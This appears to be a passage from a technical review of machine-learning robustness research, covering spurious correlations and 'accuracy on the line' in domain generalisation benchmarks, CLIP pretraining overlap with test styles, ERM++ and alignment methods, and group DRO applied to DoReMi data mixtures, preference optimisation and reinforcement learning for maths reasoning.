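On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on new data, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that such benchmarks can't show whether a method removes spurious features.

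The coloured digits make the argument concrete. Take models that follow colour on a share $t$ of images and shape on the rest. Let colour agree with the label for a share $q$ of images in the new environment. Their accuracies are

$$0.75 + 0.1\,t \quad\text{in training}, \qquad 0.75 + (q - 0.75)\,t \quad\text{in the new environment}.$$

If $q = 0.8$, relying more on colour raises both accuracies, and a benchmark would give the top rank to the model that uses only colour. If $q = 0.1$, relying more on colour raises the first accuracy and lowers the second. The benchmark penalises the use of colour only when $q$ is below 0.75. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states the general condition that the spurious correlation has to reverse or become sufficiently weak in the new environment.

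Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found that most leading benchmarks show accuracy on the line. On this view, ERM's success in DomainBed is weak evidence of whether methods like IRM remove spurious features. *Spawrious* (2023) makes the related criticism that Colored MNIST is the only DomainBed dataset with a deliberate spurious correlation.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each one got right. They then searched for subsets of examples on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. The table gives the largest such subset with a correlation of about $-0.3$ or lower.

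| Dataset | Test examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the whole test set and $-0.60$ on the subset. Models that performed better overall tended to do worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

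Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues chose the examples with one set of models and measured the correlation with another, to check that the result was not just a product of searching for negative correlations. The negative correlation also held, though more weakly, when the two sets used different types of network. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero.

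These checks show that the pattern is real, but not that spurious features cause it. Mislabelled images could also produce it, because a better model is more likely to predict the true class and so disagree with the wrong label. Mislabelling might account for 250 pictures in PACS, but it is less likely to explain most of a test set of X-rays.

### Replies to the criticism

Accuracy on the line depends on the models as well as the data. Suppose colour agrees with 60% of labels in the new environment. A weak model that uses only shape, and uses it poorly, might score 60% in both environments. A strong model that relies on colour for a fifth of images scores 77% in training and 72% in the new environment. The two points lie on a rising line, even though using colour lowers the strong model's accuracy in the new environment by three points. An upward trend across very different models is therefore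 weak evidence that a spurious feature is harmless.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) likewise finds that its conditions on the data alone aren't enough to break the trend for linear models. It adds the conditions that the model gives weight to irrelevant features that shift in a harmful direction and that it has a small margin. According to *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), small shifts tend to preserve the trend, while larger ones make more features misleading and can break it.

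Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also discuss the reply that a correlation isn't spurious if it still holds in the new data. They answer that an association such as the one between gender and occupation may hold almost everywhere and still produce errors for people who don't fit it. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the test. From a benchmark with accuracy on the line, a developer can learn the average accuracy at the next hospital, provided the benchmark resembles that hospital, but not whether the model relies on a metal marker.

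Better benchmarks might not change the ranking of methods much. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to clinical data and reversed them at test time. Domain generalisation methods beat ERM significantly only when the correlation was extreme, and they still did much worse than a model that ignored the correlation. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that methods that use groups or environments are suited to simple, strongly shifting features like colour, but may not be suited to the subtle shifts in DomainBed. In its test on coloured digits, IRM beat ERM by three points with 500 training examples and by one point with 2,000.

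The most useful response is to test for particular failures as well as average accuracy. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests looking for natural events that change a correlation, such as a pandemic. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compares question-answering models' scores on new datasets with tests for known shortcuts, to check whether the scores reveal reliance on them. A hospital could test for reliance on the marker by reporting accuracy separately for X-rays with and without it.

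### A checklist for reporting a result

- Name the selection rule, and state whether it used group labels or any data from the test environment. Report results tuned on the test environment separately.
- Give the range of settings, the number tried and the total number of runs for every method, including ERM.
- Repeat the whole procedure, including the search for settings, and report the spread.
- List the accuracy in each held-out environment. Scores of 91%, 88%, 90%, 89% and 62% average 84%, which hides the one failure.
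- Say what differs between the training and test environments, including label shares, and which of those differences the method is meant to handle.
- Name the pretraining data, and say whether they could include or resemble the test images.
- Plot accuracy on familiar data against accuracy in the held-out environment for all the models in the search. If the two rise together, don't present a gain as evidence that the method removed a spurious feature.
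- Report accuracy on examples where a suspected spurious feature misleads, along with the number of such examples.
- For a failure, give the training error and the error of a new classifier fitted to the frozen features.

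## Using these methods with large pretrained models

Most networks in the earlier comparisons were pretrained on ImageNet, whose 1.3 million training images are nearly all photographs. A network trained on ImageNet and then on the photographs, paintings and cartoons in PACS had seen few sketches before it was tested on them. Developers now often start from models trained on hundreds of millions of web images. The best-known is CLIP, which learns from captioned images to place an image and a matching text close together in feature space. It can classify images without further training (zero-shot classification) by picking the text closest to the image from a list such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a horse".

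CLIP is accurate on sketches. This could mean that it generalises well from photographs, or simply that it has already seen many sketches.

### Was the new environment in the pretraining data?

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tested these explanations by training CLIP on data without the test styles (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024; published at ICLR 2025). They started from about 200 million captioned web images and labelled 19,000 of them by hand. Images with realistic fine texture, such as photographs, counted as natural. Drawings, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions, and the rest counted as ambiguous.

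They then trained classifiers to sort the whole collection by style, with thresholds strict enough that 98% of the validation images selected for each style belonged to that style. This produced 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained images of the wrong style.

In an earlier study, some of the same researchers deleted training images that closely resembled test images, and CLIP still did well. However, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, so the training data still included the styles of the test images.

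The new study trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the cleaned test sets.

| Training images | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

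Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images was slightly higher. Adding more photographs did not close the gap. With training sets of 4 to 57 million images, accuracy on most rendition tests was about 0.4 times that of a model trained on the same number of random web images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same for larger datasets, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

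CLIP still learned something general from photographs, since its 17.8% accuracy is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. The paper is inconsistent about the best mixture. Its text gives one to three natural images per rendition, but a figure caption reverses the ratio.

When CLIP is tested on PACS, the held-out sketches are no longer a new environment in this report's sense, because CLIP already learned about sketches in pretraining. The test partly measures how well training on the other three styles preserves what it learned. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on slides from a hospital whose stain is rare on the web.

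### Better training with the same objective

Even before CLIP became the usual starting point, improvements to ordinary training could matter more than the choice of objective. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, kept ERM's objective and a ResNet-50, but changed the training in several ways:

- They used validation data to decide how long to train, then retrained on all the data, including the validation images.
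- They started from ImageNet weights trained with AugMix, which mixes distorted versions of each image and teaches the network to classify them consistently.
- They trained only the new last layer for the first 500 steps, so that its random starting values wouldn't disrupt the pretrained features.
- They averaged the network's parameters over the rest of training.

They report an improvement of more than 5% over standard ERM across five DomainBed datasets. In the earlier results they list, CORAL beats ERM by only 0.3 points (64.5% against 64.2%). They also tried four versions of ResNet-50 with ImageNet accuracies from 76.1% to 80.7%, and the most accurate one was not the best starting point for new environments.

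CORAL also benefits from better training. In the same list, ERM scores 66.9% and CORAL 67.3% when trained with SWAD, which also averages parameters. Averaging therefore adds almost three points to either method, and alignment adds less than half a point.

### Alignment on vision-language models

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, ran a similar comparison on a version of CLIP. They also scored how well the model had learned each test image in pretraining by measuring, before any fine-tuning, the similarity between the image's features and those of the text for its correct label. They removed images with very low scores, many of which were mislabelled, and those with very high scores, which often contained the class name in writing. They then split the rest into well-learned and poorly learned images.

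Each method was then trained on all but one environment of each dataset, as in DomainBed. The table shows average accuracy (%) across five datasets. The last column also includes the images left out of the split.

| Method | Well learned | Poorly learned | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| SWAD | 78.6 | 51.1 | 72.2 |
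| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 | 75.0 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| Training on the test environment too | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

CORAL is slightly less accurate than ERM in every column, and both are less accurate than the pretrained model without fine-tuning. MIRO and CLIPood, the two most accurate methods that don't use the test environment, keep the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained one.

All the methods do much worse on the poorly learned images, which Teterwak and colleagues take as evidence that current methods mostly exploit pretraining instead of learning new general features. But some of these images are also harder, since even the model trained on the test environment loses 15 points on them, compared with 28 for CLIPood.

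Pretraining fell furthest short on Terra Incognita's wildlife camera images. Accuracy was 33.2% without fine-tuning, 39.0% with ERM and 58.5% with CLIPood, compared with 92.4% for the model also trained on the test environment. A developer adding a new camera would gain far more from labelling its images than from any method in the table.

Fine-tuning can also improve CLIP. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that, on the same five datasets, CLIP scored 70.3% without fine-tuning and 74.3% with ERM. The paper's own method, which merges models trained on different environments, scored 4.7 points higher than ERM. The two studies' ERM scores differ by almost nine points, compared with half a point between ERM and CORAL in the table. Different pretrained weights may explain some of this gap, but the details of fine-tuning probably matter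 too.

In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested domain-adversarial training (DANN) by fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet and evaluating it on 33 other datasets. To make the test harder, they first tried to make CLIP forget the styles in DomainNet. They trained it so that a classifier couldn't distinguish the features of DomainNet images from those of random noise, and continued ordinary training on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its other knowledge.

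The forgetting was not very selective. Accuracy on DomainNet's clipart fell from 64.3% to 53.0%, but average accuracy on the 33 test datasets also fell, from 51.1% to 45.5%. The table shows the results of fine-tuning this model.

| Method | ImageNet only | ImageNet and captioned images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 43.6 | 49.0 |
| DANN | 42.5 | 47.5 |
| CLIP-DCA | 48.6 | 52.1 |

DANN lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 1.5 points, while adding the captioned images raised it by at least 3.5 points for every method. Son and colleagues argue that making all features look alike destroys useful knowledge about styles. Their method instead adds a second output that learns to recognise styles. The method, called CLIP-DCA, also penalises correlation between this output and the classification output. Without this penalty, learning about styles gave almost no improvement over plain fine-tuning.

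This suggests that invariance can help if it applies only to the final output. However, ImageNet was the only labelled source, and the variety of styles came from computer-generated images, so the results may not apply to a developer with labelled data from several hospitals. Neither this comparison nor the one with CORAL includes group DRO or MLDG.

### Choosing the mixture of training text

Language models learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in text from sources such as websites, books and computer code. Developers have to decide how much text to take from each source. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, make this choice using group DRO, with the sources as groups:

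1. Train a small reference model on a default mixture.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, with group DRO. The loss for each source is the excess loss, meaning the proxy's loss minus the reference model's.
3. Average each source's weight over all the steps of that training.
4. Train a large model in the ordinary way on text sampled with these average weights.

The objective in step 2 is

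$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q\in\Delta_m}\;\sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g\,\big[R_g(\theta)-R_g(\theta_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

DoReMi subtracts the reference model's loss, whereas minimax regret optimisation subtracts an estimate of the best achievable loss. In both methods, the subtraction prevents training from concentrating on groups that are simply hard, which for DoReMi means unpredictable text.

Xie and colleagues applied this to The Pile, which has 22 sources. They used models with 280 million parameters to choose each source's share of the training data for a model with 8 billion. The share of one broad collection of web pages rose from 11% to 61%, while that of scientific papers from arXiv fell from 11% to 0.4%. The large model's loss on held-out text fell for every source, including those whose share was reduced. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable text takes few examples to learn, that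 there is little to learn from very unpredictable text, and that training on other sources helps with both.

The model also scored 6.5 points higher on five question-answering and text-completion tasks, and it matched the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Choosing the weights took 8% of the computation needed to train the large model.

How well the weights transfer to the large model depends on the size of the small models. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's loss per token.

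| Parameters of the small models | Average over sources | Worst source |
|---|---|---|
| None (default mixture) | 1.64 | 1.71 |
| 70 million | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| 150 million | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| 280 million | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| 1 billion | 1.54 | 1.58 |

All four sets of weights beat the default, but the largest proxy did not give the best ones. Its weights also favoured a different collection of web pages. This suggests that there may be several good mixtures and that the weights shouldn't be read as a measure of each source's value. Xie and colleagues leave open how far such weights transfer.

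The 1-billion-parameter proxy did worse on all 22 sources than a model of the same size trained on the default mixture. But when Xie and colleagues used the average source weights from its training to sample text for ordinary training, they got a better model. They suspect that sampling works better than multiplying the losses by weights, which is what group DRO does. In this case, group DRO was more useful for finding fixed weights than for training the final model.

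Xie and colleagues did not hold out any of the 22 sources. The five tasks partly test generalisation because they aren't among those sources, but some are closely related to them. TriviaQA, for example, draws on Wikipedia, which is one of the sources.

### Training on the preferences of the worst-off group

After pretraining, developers often train a language model on human preferences. Annotators see two responses to a prompt and choose the one they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like it. If most annotators share one view, minimising the average loss mainly satisfies them. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) instead minimises the loss of the group of annotators with the highest loss, where groups might be countries or teams within a company.

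They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate model of what people like. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, define

$$z_g = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x,g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x,g)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x,g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x,g)}\right].$$

Here $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ those of the model before preference training, and $\beta$ is a constant. The objective is

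$$\min_\pi\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(z_g)\big],$$

where the average is over group $g$'s comparisons and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. An unchanged model has $z_g = 0$ and a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for every group. If ordinary training pushes a small group's loss above 0.69, that group is worse off than before training, even though the average has fallen. The algorithm gives such a group more weight, much as in ordinary group DRO.

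Unlike in ordinary group DRO, the prompt includes the group $g$, so the model can give each group the response it prefers. Without the group in the prompt, two groups that prefer opposite responses to the same prompt would have losses $-\log\sigma(z)$ and $-\log\sigma(-z)$. The larger of the two is lowest at $z = 0$, so the model would minimise the worst-group loss by learning nothing from either group.

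Ramesh and colleagues report that, on global opinion survey data, their method improved results for the worst-off groups and reduced differences in loss between groups. They acknowledge that focusing on the worst group may lower average performance. The objective covers only the groups in the training data and mixtures of them, so it gives no guarantee for users from a country missing from the data. Such users would also need a group description that the model had never trained on.

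### Difficulty levels in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a language model attempts maths questions and receives a reward for each correct answer. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same question by subtracting their average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If one of four attempts is right, that attempt scores 1.73 and the others score $-0.58$ each, so training makes the correct attempt more likely. The "group" in GRPO is a set of attempts at one question. Ramesh and colleagues use the same abbreviation for their method.

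*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions into groups by how often the model has recently solved them. A question counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts is right. Questions solved less than 10% of the time form one group, those solved 10% to 20% of the time form the next, and so on. Questions change groups as the model improves.

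Their first method gives more weight to groups with a higher loss. The second changes how many attempts the model makes at each question, while keeping the average at four. In theory, the number of attempts per question in each group should be proportional to the square root of the variance of that group's gradient estimates. If two equally common groups have variances of 1 and 9, the first should get two attempts per question and the second six. This lowers the average noise by 20% compared with four attempts each.

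They trained the models on about 14,000 maths questions and tested them on several sets of new questions. The table gives the percentage of questions for which at least one of eight attempts was right.

| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | Weighted groups | Reallocated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

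These gains are substantial, but they come from the best checkpoint of each run. If that checkpoint was chosen using the test questions, all the figures are somewhat too high. In a separate study on the MATH dataset, weighting the groups raised first-attempt accuracy in the worst group from 33.9% to 39.6%.

In a summary of training, the first method put most of the weight on questions the model solved 60% to 90% of the time, not on the hardest ones. This may be sensible, because a question provides no reward signal when every attempt at it fails and all the rewards are equal.

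The loss that sets the weights is also an indirect measure of difficulty. The scores for each question average zero, so before the first update on a batch, the loss Panaganti and colleagues define contains only a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The "worst" group in this objective may therefore not be the one with the lowest accuracy.

The experiments didn't hold out a difficulty level, and doing so would mean little, since every question belongs to some level and can move to another. GPQA, a set of science questions, is the closest thing to a new environment, because all the training questions were about maths. Weighting the groups raised average accuracy on GPQA from 35.5% to 40.9% for the 4-billion-parameter model, but only from 42.3% to 43.8% for the largest model.
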